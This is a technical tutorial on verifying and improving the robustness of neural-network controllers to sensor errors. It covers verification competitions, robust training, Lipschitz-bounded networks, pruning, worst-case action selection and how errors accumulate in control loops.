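A verifier usually searches for a counterexample before it tries to prove the property. Li and colleagues use projected gradient descent, which starts from many readings in the perturbation set, moves each one in the direction that brings it closest to violating the property, and moves it back into the set if it leaves. For example, a search that starts at y = 0.02 refutes the claim that u is at most 0.04 by following the slope upwards to y = 0.1, where u is 0.05.

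If the search finds no counterexample, the verifier computes linear bounds once over the whole box. If these don't prove the property, it begins branch and bound and also searches the smaller boxes for counterexamples. The run ends with a proof, a counterexample or, when the time limit expires, "unknown".

Gradient searches can miss narrow spikes. On the three-unit spike from the first section, the gradient is zero everywhere outside a stretch 0.002 wide. If a search starts from a hundred random points between 0 and 1, there is only an 18% chance that at least one lands in that stretch.

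An "unknown" result still gives the engineer a range for the true action deviation. The largest deviation the search found is the lower limit, and the certified bound is the upper limit. If the search found a deviation of 0.05 and the bound is 0.15, a tighter method might bring the bound down to as little as 0.05. If the two limits are close, more computing won't lower the bound much, and the controller itself is too sensitive.

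A claimed proof is harder to check than a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network on it, and some claimed proofs have been wrong. The 2025 competition included 50 properties for which the designers had hidden a counterexample in the network. Kaulen and colleagues report that the verifier NeuralSAT marked 12 of these properties as proved and another verifier, CORA, marked 18. Under one of the two scoring rules used that year, all 30 false proofs earned full points.

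One entrant, SobolBox, reports a property as proved when its samples and local searches find nothing close to a violation, and its author calls these answers unsound. Another, NNV, has a mode for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. An engineer therefore needs to know which method produced a "verified" result.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight of 13 verifiers gave at least one answer that the organisers scored as incorrect, including invalid counterexamples. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, had one. A correct answer earned 10 points, an incorrect one lost 150 and "unknown" carried no penalty, so the scoring discouraged guessing. The organisers eventually want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

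### Rounding errors

Most verifiers check claims about real numbers but calculate with rounded ones. The claim that u is at least 0 leaves no margin for rounding error, because u is exactly 0 at y = 0. In a larger network with the same property, rounding could turn that 0 into a tiny negative number, and the verifier would report a counterexample that doesn't exist in exact arithmetic.

In 2025, the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. For 2026, they standardised the software that checks counterexamples. A counterexample counts as a refutation if it violates the property when run with that software. If it falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the verifier that found it still gets its points, but the result can't overturn another verifier's proof.

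This compromise affected the results on a set of 50 queries about adaptive cruise control. α,β-CROWN proved 34 and refuted 16, while two other verifiers each refuted 17. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, verifiers earned points for opposite answers on at least one query. None of the three received a penalty, so the property in question probably holds or fails by less than the tolerance.

Engineers can avoid most such cases by leaving a margin. If the machine tolerates a deviation of 0.7 newtons, certifying a limit of 0.69 leaves a margin far larger than ordinary rounding error. Some verifiers also round every lower limit down and every upper limit up. According to Ladner and colleagues, the verifier PyRAT is sound under rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Neither measure fully covers the deployed network, which may add its numbers in a different order from the verifier. Szász and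 colleagues built networks designed to exploit this difference.

### Speed and scale in 2025 and 2026

In 2026, α,β-CROWN won the competition for at least the second year running. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, or 94%. Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 queries with no incorrect answers. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

Several of the competition's sets of queries concern control:

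| Queries | Number | Verifiers that solved all, 2025 | Verifiers that solved all, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning advisories for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 186 | 3 | 3 |
| Steering a taxiing aircraft from generated camera images | 60 | 5 | 8 |
| Safety certificates for simulated control tasks | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| Stability of a simulated quadrotor | 80 | 1 | 2 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 50 | not included | 1 |

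The counts exclude SobolBox. The taxiing queries are the closest to an action-deviation query. They test whether the controller's output stays within a band around a linear formula. The safety and stability queries combine the controller, a model of the physics and a certificate function in one network, so the same verifiers can prove properties of the whole control loop.

The aircraft networks are those from *Reluplex*, with 300 units and five inputs. Verifying these properties originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds for each of the first 45 queries, not counting start-up. The rover network from earlier is about the same size, so similar times seem plausible for a single state.

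At two seconds each, the 720 overlapping certificates that cover the two-input balancing controller would take 24 minutes to compute, and the 6.9 million for the four-input version would take 160 days. Processing many boxes at once would shorten this, but such long computing times are why a regional query with two copies can be worth its extra difficulty.

Branch and bound accounts for much of the success on control problems. SuperSimple, a 2026 entrant, deliberately omits it and uses only a counterexample search and linear bounds with optimised slopes. It proved 54 of the 139 aircraft properties that the best verifiers proved, 14 of 59 for the taxiing controller and none of the six safety certificates, but 120 of 121 on a set of malware classifiers. The control queries tend to cover wide ranges of states, where a single set of linear bounds is loose, but they have few inputs, which keeps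 splitting practical.

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million weights, though some of those properties let only a single pixel vary. It proved only 123 of 200 properties for two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 weights each. Transformers multiply computed quantities together and use other curved functions, which straight lines fit less closely than a ReLU.

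The verifier ACT reported that it had proved all 200 transformer properties, but the competition results don't show whether it was right. The designers had removed every property for which they could find a counterexample, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other queries.

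## Making a controller less sensitive to sensor error

Suppose a machine tolerates a force deviation of up to 1.5 newtons. At a lean of 3 degrees, sensor errors within the noise bounds can change the balancing controller's force by as much as 2.5 newtons. This is the exact worst case, so a better verifier won't lower it. The engineer needs better sensors or a less sensitive controller.

This controller is simple enough to repair by hand. Between 3 and 3.2 degrees its force climbs 1.8 newtons more than the usual slope of 1 newton per degree would give. The engineer can spread those 1.8 newtons over the range from 2.2 to 4 degrees:

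F(θ, ω) = θ + 0.1ω + ReLU(θ − 2.2) − ReLU(θ − 4).

The steepest slope is now 2 newtons per degree, so the largest deviation is 2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.2 newtons, which is within the tolerance. Between 2.2 and 4 degrees, the new force differs from the old one by up to 0.8 newtons. If the steep stretch helped balance the pole, the new controller will balance it less well.

The rover network has 17,000 weights, too many to edit this way. For a network of that size, the engineer has to change its training, its structure or the rule that turns its outputs into actions.

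### Penalising sensitivity during training

A training program can penalise a network for responding to errors in its observations. Zhang and colleagues add such a penalty, called a regulariser, to the usual training objective. Their main version is for Gaussian controllers, which compute a mean action μ(s) and then draw the action from a bell curve around it with covariance Σ. At a state s, the penalty is

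R(s) = ½ · max over ŝ in B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s)),

where B(s) is the perturbation set. The program adds this up over the states visited in training and multiplies the sum by a weight κ.

For a single action with standard deviation σ, the penalty is η²/(2σ²), where η is the action deviation. If the original balancing controller drew its force with a standard deviation of 1 newton, the penalty would be 0.245 at a lean of 1 degree and 3.125 at 3 degrees. During training, the penalty would therefore fall mostly on the steep stretch.

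The maximum inside the penalty is hard to compute. Gradient ascent can't start from the true state, because the penalty has zero slope there. Zhang and colleagues use two other methods. Convex relaxation, the family of methods that includes linear bound propagation, gives an upper bound on the maximum, and lowering that bound during training also limits the true maximum. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is gradient ascent with a random change added at each step, which moves the search off its starting point. SGLD finds a damaging observation but perhaps not the worst one, so its estimate of the maximum can be too low.

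For discrete actions, the penalty instead encourages a margin between the highest score and the others. The training method can strongly affect how many of a controller's decisions can be certified. Two controllers for the video game Pong, one trained with a gradient search and the other with convex relaxation, both kept a perfect score of 21 under attack. The bounds certified every decision of the controller trained with convex relaxation, but none of the other's. The controller trained with a gradient search may be equally robust, but the only evidence is that the attacks failed.

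The penalty also raised the rewards of controllers for simulated robots under attack. These are averages over 50 episodes, and the attacked figure is the lowest under five kinds of attack:

| Task | Training | Reward without attack | Reward under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | Ordinary | 5,271 | 884 |
| Humanoid | Penalty, SGLD | 6,624 | 6,074 |
| Humanoid | Penalty, convex relaxation | 6,401 | 4,690 |
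| Hopper (one leg) | Ordinary | 3,168 | 733 |
| Hopper (one leg) | Penalty, SGLD | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Hopper (one leg) | Penalty, convex relaxation | 3,704 | 1,224 |

In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, attacks cut an ordinary controller's reward from 1,000 to 92. Under attack, a controller trained with the convex penalty still earned 1,000, and one trained with SGLD earned 423. Simply training on attacked observations worked badly, and the Hopper controllers trained that way earned less than 200 even without an attack.

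### From action changes to lost reward

The penalty rests on a theorem. Let D be the largest total variation distance between the controller's action probabilities at a true state and at an allowed observation of it. (The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.) From any starting state, the worst adversary lowers the expected discounted reward by at most αD, where

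α = 2·[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²]·R_max,

γ is the discount factor and R_max is the largest reward for one step.

The bound is proved but very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is 19,802, while the total discounted reward can't exceed 100. The bound is informative only if D is below about 0.005, meaning no allowed error changes the probability of any set of actions by more than half a percentage point. A controller that has to react to small changes in its readings will rarely meet that condition. The theorem gives a reason to reduce D, but it doesn't certify the rewards in the table.

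### Why no controller may be best everywhere

Smoothing the network also doesn't guarantee finding an ideal controller, because one may not exist. In the earlier three-state example, the adversary can show the controller any state. To earn the maximum from two of the states, a controller must choose the first action whatever it observes. But that rule earns nothing from the third state, where choosing at random does better.

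No stationary controller, meaning a fixed rule that depends only on the current observation, is best from all three starting states. An engineer facing such a problem has to decide which starting states matter most.

The example also shows that randomness can help. In an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic controller is always at least as good as any random one. Here, six of the eight deterministic controllers get no reward from any state, because the adversary can always present an observation that triggers the wrong action. Always choosing the second action is worth about 33 from each state, which is less than choosing at random.

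### Training against a learned adversary

A controller with memory can sometimes do better than any stationary one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, describe a small grid with traps and a target, where an adversary shifts the observed position by one square. The controller that is best with exact observations repeatedly moves into a trap. A controller with eight memory states, computed for that adversary, collects almost the full reward.

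The same work introduced a stronger attack. If the controller is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process, where its action is the false observation and its reward is the negative of the controller's. An optimal adversary exists under mild conditions, and reinforcement learning can search for it without access to the controller's weights. In practice the adversary is another neural network and may fall short of the optimum, so the controller's true worst-case reward can be lower than the reward measured under this attack.

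On all four simulated robots tested, the learned adversary lowered rewards more than any of five other attacks. An ordinary controller for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, earned 7,117 without an attack, 489 under the strongest of the other attacks, and −660 under the learned adversary, which made it run backwards. A controller trained with the 2020 penalty for Ant, a four-legged robot, earned 4,292 without an attack, 3,412 under the strongest of the other attacks, and 2,511 under the learned adversary. A better attack could lower such scores further, but it would not invalidate a correct proof.

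In alternating training, the researchers improved the controller against the adversary, then the adversary against the controller, and so on. They also tried giving the controller a memory in the form of an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next. For each method they trained 21 controllers and reported the one with median robustness. The attacked figures are the lowest over six kinds of attack:

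| Training | HalfCheetah, no attack | HalfCheetah, attacked | Ant, no attack | Ant, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7,117 | −660 | 5,687 | −872 |
| Penalty | 3,632 | 3,028 | 4,292 | 2,511 |
| Alternating | 5,417 | 2,170 | 4,894 | 33 |
| Alternating, memory | 5,766 | 2,485 | 5,612 | 716 |
| Alternating, memory, penalty | 6,157 | 4,806 | 5,359 | 3,765 |

With the penalty alone, the HalfCheetah controller lost about half of its reward without an attack. Combining all three methods recovered most of that loss and gave the best results under attack. Alternating training without the penalty helped the Ant controller only slightly, perhaps because the network could still respond sharply to small errors that the training adversary had not found. Too heavy a penalty can also reduce the reward without an attack. On Hopper, the controller trained with the largest κ tested earned 1,436,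 compared with 3,705 for the standard penalty-trained controller.

None of this table's figures for controllers under attack is a proved bound. For the controllers with memory, the researchers approximated the penalty with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) because convex relaxations of LSTMs take a lot of computation. In 2026, Huang and colleagues returned to training on guaranteed ranges for the small last part of their robot-arm controllers.

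### Limiting the Lipschitz constant by construction

A network's structure can also guarantee a Lipschitz constant of at most L, whatever weights training produces. The guarantee then covers every state and noise bound without a verifier. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) compares four such structures. In each, every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so their composition does too. Multiplying the network's input and output each by √L raises the limit to L.

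The simplest structure uses spectral normalisation, which divides each weight matrix by its largest stretching factor. Suppose a matrix doubles its first input and leaves the second unchanged. After normalisation, its factors are 1 and 0.5. If the next layer's factors are 0.5 and 1, the two layers together halve both inputs. The proved limit on stretching is 1 but the actual maximum is 0.5, so the network is less responsive than the limit allows. This gap can grow with every layer.

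A Cayley layer avoids this loss by preserving lengths exactly. Training adjusts a free square matrix P, and the layer computes its weights as

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, where A = P − Pᵀ.

For any P, W preserves the length of its input. For example, if P is a two-by-two matrix with a 1 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere, W rotates the input by a quarter turn.

The fourth structure, the Sandwich layer, is more flexible. (The third, AOL, makes its weight matrices almost length-preserving.) A Sandwich layer computes

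g(x) = √2·AᵀΨσ(√2·Ψ⁻¹Bx + b),

where σ is a function such as the ReLU, Ψ scales each unit by a positive number, and A and B are matrices with AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I. This A is unrelated to the one in the Cayley layer. The condition limits the weights before and after σ jointly, so one set of weights can stretch its input if the other compensates.

The Pong results show how much these differences matter. A reward of 21 is a perfect score, and the last column gives the average size, in the 2-norm, of the smallest attack that made the controller lose:

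| Structure | Proved limit L | Reward without attack | Smallest winning attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 20.1 | 19.5 |
| Spectral normalisation | 20 | −18.7 | not tested |
| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 14.8 | 21.3 |
| Cayley | 10 | 17.8 | 154 |
| Sandwich | 5 | 17.5 | 183 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 19.5 | over 200 |
| Sandwich | 100 | 20.2 | 43.3 |

With spectral normalisation and a limit of 20, the controller lost nearly every point. The Sandwich controller with a limit of 10 earned 0.6 points less reward than the ordinary controller and withstood attacks about ten times as large. Lowering the limit to 5 reduced both its reward and the size of the attacks it withstood.

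The second column lists proved limits, and the last lists measured results. Each limit caps how far an error can move the network's scores, but it doesn't guarantee that the controller wins the game. The attacks used gradients to change the scores as much as possible at each step. An adversary trained to win the game might beat the controller with a smaller error.

The limits also apply to error measured in the 2-norm. If each of n sensor channels can independently be off by up to ε, the possible errors form a box whose corners are ε√n from the centre. For a picture of 84 by 84 pixels, the bound on the output change is therefore 84 times larger than for a 2-norm error of ε.

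Barbara and colleagues also trained controllers to swing a pendulum upright. The ordinary controller scored −153 and a Sandwich controller with L = 4 scored −157, where zero would be perfect. When observations were delayed by 0.1 seconds or had an error of length 0.11, the ordinary controller could no longer hold the pendulum up, but the Sandwich controller could. The limit guarantees that an error of that length changes the Sandwich network's output by at most 0.44, but the evidence that the controller holds the pendulum up comes from simulation.

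At L = 3, the pendulum controllers performed worse. The best way to swing up a pendulum involves abrupt torque reversals, and a network with such a low limit can't reproduce them. A fixed limit applies everywhere, whereas a penalty lets training accept a steep response where the reward justifies it.

### Pruning

Pruning means setting some of a network's weights to zero, usually to make it smaller and faster. Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, prove that pruning never raises a certain bound on the reward lost to observation errors. The bound is

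reward lost ≤ α·c·L̃·ε,

with the α of the earlier theorem and a constant c that depends on how random the controller's actions are. L̃ is a product of one number per layer that overestimates the Lipschitz constant. Each of these numbers depends only on the absolute sizes of the weights and never rises when a weight shrinks to zero.

The proof covers the bound, but the controller's real sensitivity can still increase. The original balancing controller has output weights of 1, 9 and −9. If the engineer removes the −9, the product of layer norms from the previous section falls from 13.3 to 7.0 newtons, and L̃ falls too. But the −9 ends the steep stretch at 3.2 degrees. Without it, the force rises by 10 newtons per degree at every lean above 3 degrees, and the largest true deviation increases from 2.5 to 5.2 newtons. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that a tighter bound, based on the network's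 slopes at a given state, may rise after pruning.

Their bound is also too loose to certify a useful controller. In their experiments the actions have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.99, so α·c is about 79,000 times the largest one-step reward. No attack can reduce the total discounted reward by more than 200 times that one-step reward. With the error limit of 0.075 used for Hopper, the bound is therefore informative only if L̃ is below 0.034, and the mean action of such a network would barely respond to its sensors.

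Pedley and colleagues pruned controllers for Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d (a two-legged walker) during training, with five runs per setting. They used the 2020 penalty to train both the pruned controllers and the unpruned ones they compared them with, so any gain from pruning is in addition to the penalty's effect. In Hopper, removing the smallest 30% of the weights raised the average reward under attack by 26% and left the reward without an attack unchanged. The best amount of pruning varied from 30% to 90% across tasks and methods. The researchers picked each of these amounts after seeing the results, so the reported gains are probably larger than an engineer should expect.

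The gains were also unreliable from run to run. Of the worst runs for each of 12 combinations of task and pruning method, seven scored below the unpruned baseline, and one reached only 22% of it. The researchers describe gains of up to 25% as "certified robustness", but the experiments measured reward under attack. The four attacks they list do not include the learned adversary of 2021.

Removing the smallest weights first can also remove something the controller needs. In the balancing controller, the smallest weight is the 0.1 on the rate of lean. Deleting it lowers the deviation at 1 degree from 0.7 to 0.5 newtons, but the controller then no longer responds to how fast the pole is falling. The whole loop can therefore behave worse even though the controller is less sensitive.

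### Choosing the action with the best worst case

An engineer who can't retrain the network can still change how the machine uses it. In CARRL, the run-time method of Everett and colleagues described earlier, the network estimates the total future reward Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. An ordinary controller picks the action with the highest estimate at the observation o, whereas CARRL finds a guaranteed lower bound on each action's estimate over all states consistent with o and picks the action with the highest bound.

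Linear bound propagation produces a lower bound on each estimate, with a slope Aᵢ for each channel and a constant Γ. Its minimum over the possible states has a closed form:

Q_low(o, a) = A·o + Γ − ‖(ε₁A₁, …, εₙAₙ)‖_q.

If the perturbation set is a box, q is 1 and the last term is the sum of the products' absolute values.

Suppose the sensors show the pole almost upright. The network's estimate is 82 for pushing left and 80 for pushing right, so an ordinary controller pushes left. The estimate for pushing left falls by 20 for each degree the pole leans further right and by 2 for each degree per second it rotates faster to the right. With the usual noise bounds of 0.5 degrees and 2 degrees per second, it can be as low as 82 − 10 − 4 = 68. The estimate for pushing right rises by 8 and 1 for the same changes, so it can be as low as 80 − 4 − 2 = 74. CARRL pushes right because that action has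 the higher worst-case estimate.

CARRL also returns a certificate of suboptimality, which is the highest upper bound on any action's estimate minus the lower bound for the chosen action. Here the highest upper bound is 96, for pushing left, and the lower bound for the chosen action, pushing right, is 74, so the certificate is 96 − 74 = 22. Whatever the true state is, the network's estimate for pushing right in that state is at most 22 below its highest estimate.

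This certificate applies to the network's value estimates, not the true return. Everett and colleagues assume that training has made the estimates exact, though they acknowledge that real training does not. If each estimate could be off by 10, the certificate would have to grow from 22 to 42. Even exact estimates would leave a gap, because they measure the reward for acting optimally with exact observations at every later step, while a machine with noisy sensors will keep misreading the state.

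The main test was a simulated robot that moves at 1 metre per second and chooses among 11 headings to avoid another moving agent. It earns 1 for reaching its goal and −0.25 for a collision. Everett and colleagues disturbed the observed position of the other agent and found that collisions became rarer as they raised the ε assumed in CARRL. The reward rose until ε was about 0.1 and dropped sharply above about 0.2. At 2.0, the robot ran away from the other agent and never reached its goal. Running away earns 0, which is better than the collision that could happen in the worst case. The researchers add that large values of ε include states unlike those in training, and that the estimates for these states are poor.

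The calculation is fast enough to run at every step, taking 1.85 milliseconds per decision in this task compared with 0.30 for the network alone. The bounds come from a 2018 method that gives both lines around a ReLU the same slope, and current verifiers tighten these bounds by optimising the lower slope. But tighter bounds might not change many decisions at low noise, because for ε below 0.1 a slower and more precise method chose the same action in over 99% of steps.

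In the first paper on CARRL, *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lütjens, Everett and How (2019) measured an average reward of 199 out of 200 on the cart-pole without noise. Uniform random noise of up to 0.25 in every channel cut the average to 141, and CARRL raised it to 180.

The certificate didn't apply to most of the steps that produced these measured rewards. CARRL assumed errors of at most 0.05, but the noise allowed errors up to 0.25. All four errors fall within 0.05 with probability 0.2⁴, or once in 625 steps on average. The noise limit is also hard to interpret because the same number is used for every channel. If the angle was in radians, as in Gymnasium, 0.25 is about 14 degrees, more than the lean that ends an episode.

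A later cart-pole experiment by Everett and colleagues did use a large enough ε. An attack with errors of up to 0.075 cut the reward from 200 to 105, and CARRL with ε = 0.1 restored it to 200. But the attack used only a single gradient step, aimed at the undefended controller's worst action. An adversary trained against CARRL itself would be a harder test.

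## Why small errors at every step can add up to failure

Spreading out the balancing controller's steep stretch roughly halved its largest action deviation, from 2.5 to 1.2 newtons. But we can't tell from that figure how far the pole will lean after fifty steps with sensor errors. Each deviation changes the pole's true lean, which changes the next action, and this feedback may shrink or enlarge the change in lean before the next error.

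### The gap between a noisy run and an exact one

Take two runs that start in the same state. In one of them the sensors are exact, and the state x follows

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(xₜ)).

In the other, every reading has an error δ within the noise bound, and the state y follows

yₜ₊₁ = f(yₜ, π(yₜ + δₜ)).

The gap gₜ is the distance ‖yₜ − xₜ‖, which starts at 0. We can bound the next gap by introducing a third state, f(yₜ, π(yₜ)), which the noisy run would reach if its current reading were exact.

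The noisy run misses this third state only because its action is off, by at most η. If changing the action by one unit moves the next state by at most L, the miss is at most Lη. (L describes the physics here, not the controller.) The exact run misses the third state only because the two runs began the step gₜ apart. Let ρ be the Lipschitz constant of the noise-free loop, the function that takes x to f(x, π(x)). This miss is then at most ρgₜ, and adding the two gives

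gₜ₊₁ ≤ ρ·gₜ + L·η.

Applying this T times gives

g_T ≤ Lη·(1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρ^(T−1)).

Each term is the deviation from one step, scaled by the loop's effect on it since then. If ρ is below 1, old deviations fade, and the gap never exceeds Lη/(1 − ρ), however long the run. If ρ is 1, old deviations don't fade, and the bound TLη grows linearly with T. *SegDiff* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, derives the same linear growth for a robot's prediction errors and adds that the total deviation over the run grows at least quadratically with the run's length. If ρ is above 1, old deviations grow, and the bound Lη(ρ^T − 1)/(ρ − 1) increases exponentially with T.

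A local certificate bounds η, but it can't bound ρ because it doesn't involve the physics f. The η in the recursion is the action deviation at yₜ, the state of the noisy run, so the certificate has to cover the states that sensor errors drive the machine into as well as the ones it visits when the sensors are exact.

### A loop with one adjustable number

The smallest useful example has a single state x, the lean of a pole in degrees. Left alone, the lean grows by 20% per step, and the action u shifts the next lean directly:

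x′ = 1.2x + u, with u = −k(x + δ) and |δ| ≤ ε.

The designer chooses k. Substituting the action into the physics gives x′ = (1.2 − k)x − kδ, so L is 1, the action deviation η is kε, and ρ is |1.2 − k|. If the pole starts upright, the exact run stays at 0 and the gap is simply the size of the lean. The bound from the recursion is exact in this example:

| k | Action deviation | ρ | Worst gap after 50 steps | Worst gap ever |
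|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2ε | 0.8 | 10ε | 10ε |
| 1.2 | 1.2ε | 0 | 1.2ε | 1.2ε |
| 0.3 | 0.3ε | 0.9 | 3ε | 3ε |
| 0.21 | 0.21ε | 0.99 | 8.3ε | 21ε |
| 0.2 | 0.2ε | 1 | 10ε | no limit |
| 0.1 | 0.1ε | 1.1 | 116ε | no limit |

The controller with k = 0.1 is by far the worst, although it has the smallest action deviation in the table. It corrects a tenth of the lean at each step while the pole adds a fifth. An engineer who required an action deviation of at most 0.25ε would reject the two best controllers, k = 1.2 and k = 0.3, and accept the three at the bottom of the table.

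With an angle error of up to 0.5 degrees, the lean stays within 0.6 degrees for k = 1.2, 1.5 degrees for k = 0.3 and 10.5 degrees for k = 0.21. For k = 0.1, it can pass the cart-pole's limit of 12 degrees at step 34. Setting k to 0 removes the action deviation. A pole that starts exactly upright then stays upright, but one that starts a thousandth of a degree off leans 9 degrees after 50 steps.

High sensitivity doesn't guarantee a small gap either. A controller with k = 2 overshoots upright at every correction, and at k = 2.2 and above the gap again has no limit.

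The most damaging sequence of errors depends on the controller. For k below 1.2 it is a constant error, like that of a crooked sensor, and for k above 1.2 it is an error that alternates between +ε and −ε. Random errors do much less damage. With k = 0.21 and independent errors spread evenly between −ε and ε, the standard deviation of the lean settles at 0.86ε, so a simulation with random noise would give little hint of the 21ε lean that a constant error can cause.

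In larger systems, the worst sequence of errors can require planning. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) describes a search for image disturbances that steer a taxiing aircraft off its taxiway. With disturbances of up to 0.04, pushing the network's output to its maximum at every step was enough. This failed when the limit was 0.035, but the search found a sequence that turned the aircraft right and then sharply left, off the taxiway. Errors can also match the timing of a machine's own swing, as in the cart-pole attack in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (2019).

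### Why ρ is hard to read off from the parts

A small Lipschitz constant for the controller doesn't by itself prove that ρ is below 1 for a machine that falls over when left alone. In the example, the physics multiplies a gap by 1.2 and the controller adds at most k times the gap, so ρ is at most 1.2 + k. This bound exceeds 1 for every controller and is smallest when k = 0, which means the controller does nothing. The true value of ρ is |1.2 − k|, because the controller pushes against the lean. The bound adds absolute values, so it ignores the direction of the push.

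Bounds of this kind can point in the wrong direction. *CMR* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots walking over rough ground, gives a version of the recursion for bounded observation noise. Its bound on the gap after t steps is

L_f·M·δ_max·(1 + L_f + … + L_f^(t−1)),

where L_f is the Lipschitz constant of the physics, M limits the controller's slope and δ_max is the noise bound. For the pole, L_f is 1.2 and M is k. Reducing k from 0.3 to 0.1 lowers this bound after 50 steps from about 16,400ε to 5,500ε, while the true worst gap rises from 3ε to 116ε. The derivation also leaves out a term. The gap itself changes the controller's action by up to M times the gap, and including this raises the growth factor from L_f to L_f(1 + M). The published bound holds for the pole only because this controller opposes the lean.

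A value of ρ above 1 doesn't prove that a loop is unstable. Consider a loop that takes a position p to 0.5p + 2v and a velocity v to 0.5v. A gap of 1 in velocity alone becomes a gap of 2 in position after one step. The position gap is still 2 after the second step, then falls to 1.5, 1 and 0.6. The Lipschitz constant for one step is above 2, but every gap shrinks toward zero over time.

Control theorists allow for this with an extra constant. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, use a definition of stability in which the difference between any two runs obeys

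‖xₜ₊₁ − x′ₜ₊₁‖ ≤ Cρᵗ‖x₁ − x′₁‖ + Σ Cρ^(t−j)‖uⱼ − u′ⱼ‖,

where the sum covers steps j = 1 to t, ρ is below 1, and C is at least 1 and covers the temporary growth. For a controller in its loop, u is whatever gets added to the controller's action. A misreading adds at most η, so a loop that meets this definition has a gap of at most Cη/(1 − ρ) at every later step. A local certificate supplies the η, but the engineer needs a separate proof about the loop to get C and ρ.

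The certificate also has to remain valid throughout the run. Suppose the certificate for k = 0.21 covers only leans of up to 10ε. A constant error takes the pole out of that range at step 65, and from then on the certificate no longer limits the action deviation. Similarly, a certificate for the original balancing controller at small leans stops applying once the pole reaches the steep stretch.

A large gap is not always a failure, because a run can be far from the exact run and still be safe. Two walking robots that are half a stride out of step are far apart in state, but both may be walking well. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that simulated walkers and cheetahs under several kinds of learned controller behave chaotically, which means that arbitrarily small changes of state lead to exponentially diverging runs. In some tasks, the diverging runs still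 stayed in a region that earns high rewards. A proof for such machines has to address the set of safe states directly rather than bound the gap.

### From action probabilities to lost reward

The reward-loss theorem of Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, covers a whole run without requiring ρ to be known. It limits the loss to αD, where D is the most an allowed error can shift the controller's action probabilities, measured in total variation distance. At γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800·R_max.

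A short argument gives nearly the same number. Let an exact run and a noisy run start together, and link their random draws so that their actions agree as often as possible. While the runs still coincide, their next actions differ with probability at most D. The chance that the runs have separated by the t-th action is therefore at most tD. Once they have separated, the rewards can differ by as much as 2R_max at every step. With discounting, the expected loss is at most

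2·R_max·D·(1 + 2γ + 3γ² + …) = 2·R_max·D/(1 − γ)²,

which is 20,000·R_max·D for γ = 0.99.

In this argument, everything after the first differing action counts as lost. This worst-case assumption removes the need for information about the physics, but it introduces the factor 1/(1 − γ)². The factor is no smaller for a control loop that corrects small mistakes.

For rewards that are never negative, the theorem is informative only if D is below about 0.005. If rewards can also be negative, the largest loss an error can cause doubles to 200·R_max, and the limit on D doubles to about 0.01.

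Few controllers with continuous actions have a total variation distance, D, small enough for the theorem to be useful. Suppose the balancing controller draws its force from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 newton. Its action deviation of 0.7 newtons at a lean of 1 degree gives a D of 0.27, for which the theorem allows a loss of 5,400·R_max. For D to be 0.01, the action deviation would have to be 0.025 newtons. If the controller doesn't randomise, D is 1 whenever an allowed error changes the force, even by a millionth of a newton. The theorem suits controllers with discrete actions better, because D is zero if a certificate shows that no allowed error changes the action.

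Zhang and colleagues also prove that the worst case can be computed exactly for a problem with a manageable number of states. The calculation starts with any guess at each state's value, then repeatedly replaces each value with the lowest expected reward that an allowed misreading can produce, including the discounted value of the next state. Each sweep multiplies the remaining error by at most γ, so at γ = 0.99 about 460 sweeps reduce it a hundredfold. This calculation uses the physics and accounts for the control loop's ability to recover from errors. But it needs a list of states, and a grid of 100 values for each of the cart-pole's four channels has 100 million entries.

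### Finding the smallest error that causes a failure

A bound on the gap gives the most damage an error of a given size could do. In *Provable Observation Noise Robustness for Neural Network Control Systems*, Krish and colleagues find the smallest error that can make the machine fail. Their method combines a verifier with a tree search and applies to controllers with discrete actions.

The root of the tree is a starting state, and the branches are the actions the controller could take there. The controller takes one of these actions when its readings are exact, so that branch requires no reading error. For every other action, the method finds the smallest reading error that would make the controller choose it. The verifier, a program called nnenum, can only determine whether some error within a given noise bound has that effect, so a binary search finds the smallest such bound to within 0.01%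 of the sensor's range. A simulator then computes the next true state from the current true state and the wrong action.

The search ranks each path by the largest error anywhere along it and always extends the path where that error is smallest. Suppose a cart-pole controller would push left at the root, and an error of 1.2% of the sensor range makes it push right. If another wrong push then needs an error of only 0.9%, the largest error on the path with both mistakes is still 1.2%. Another path begins with the correct push but needs an error of 1.5% at the second step, so the search extends it only when no path with a smaller largest error is left.

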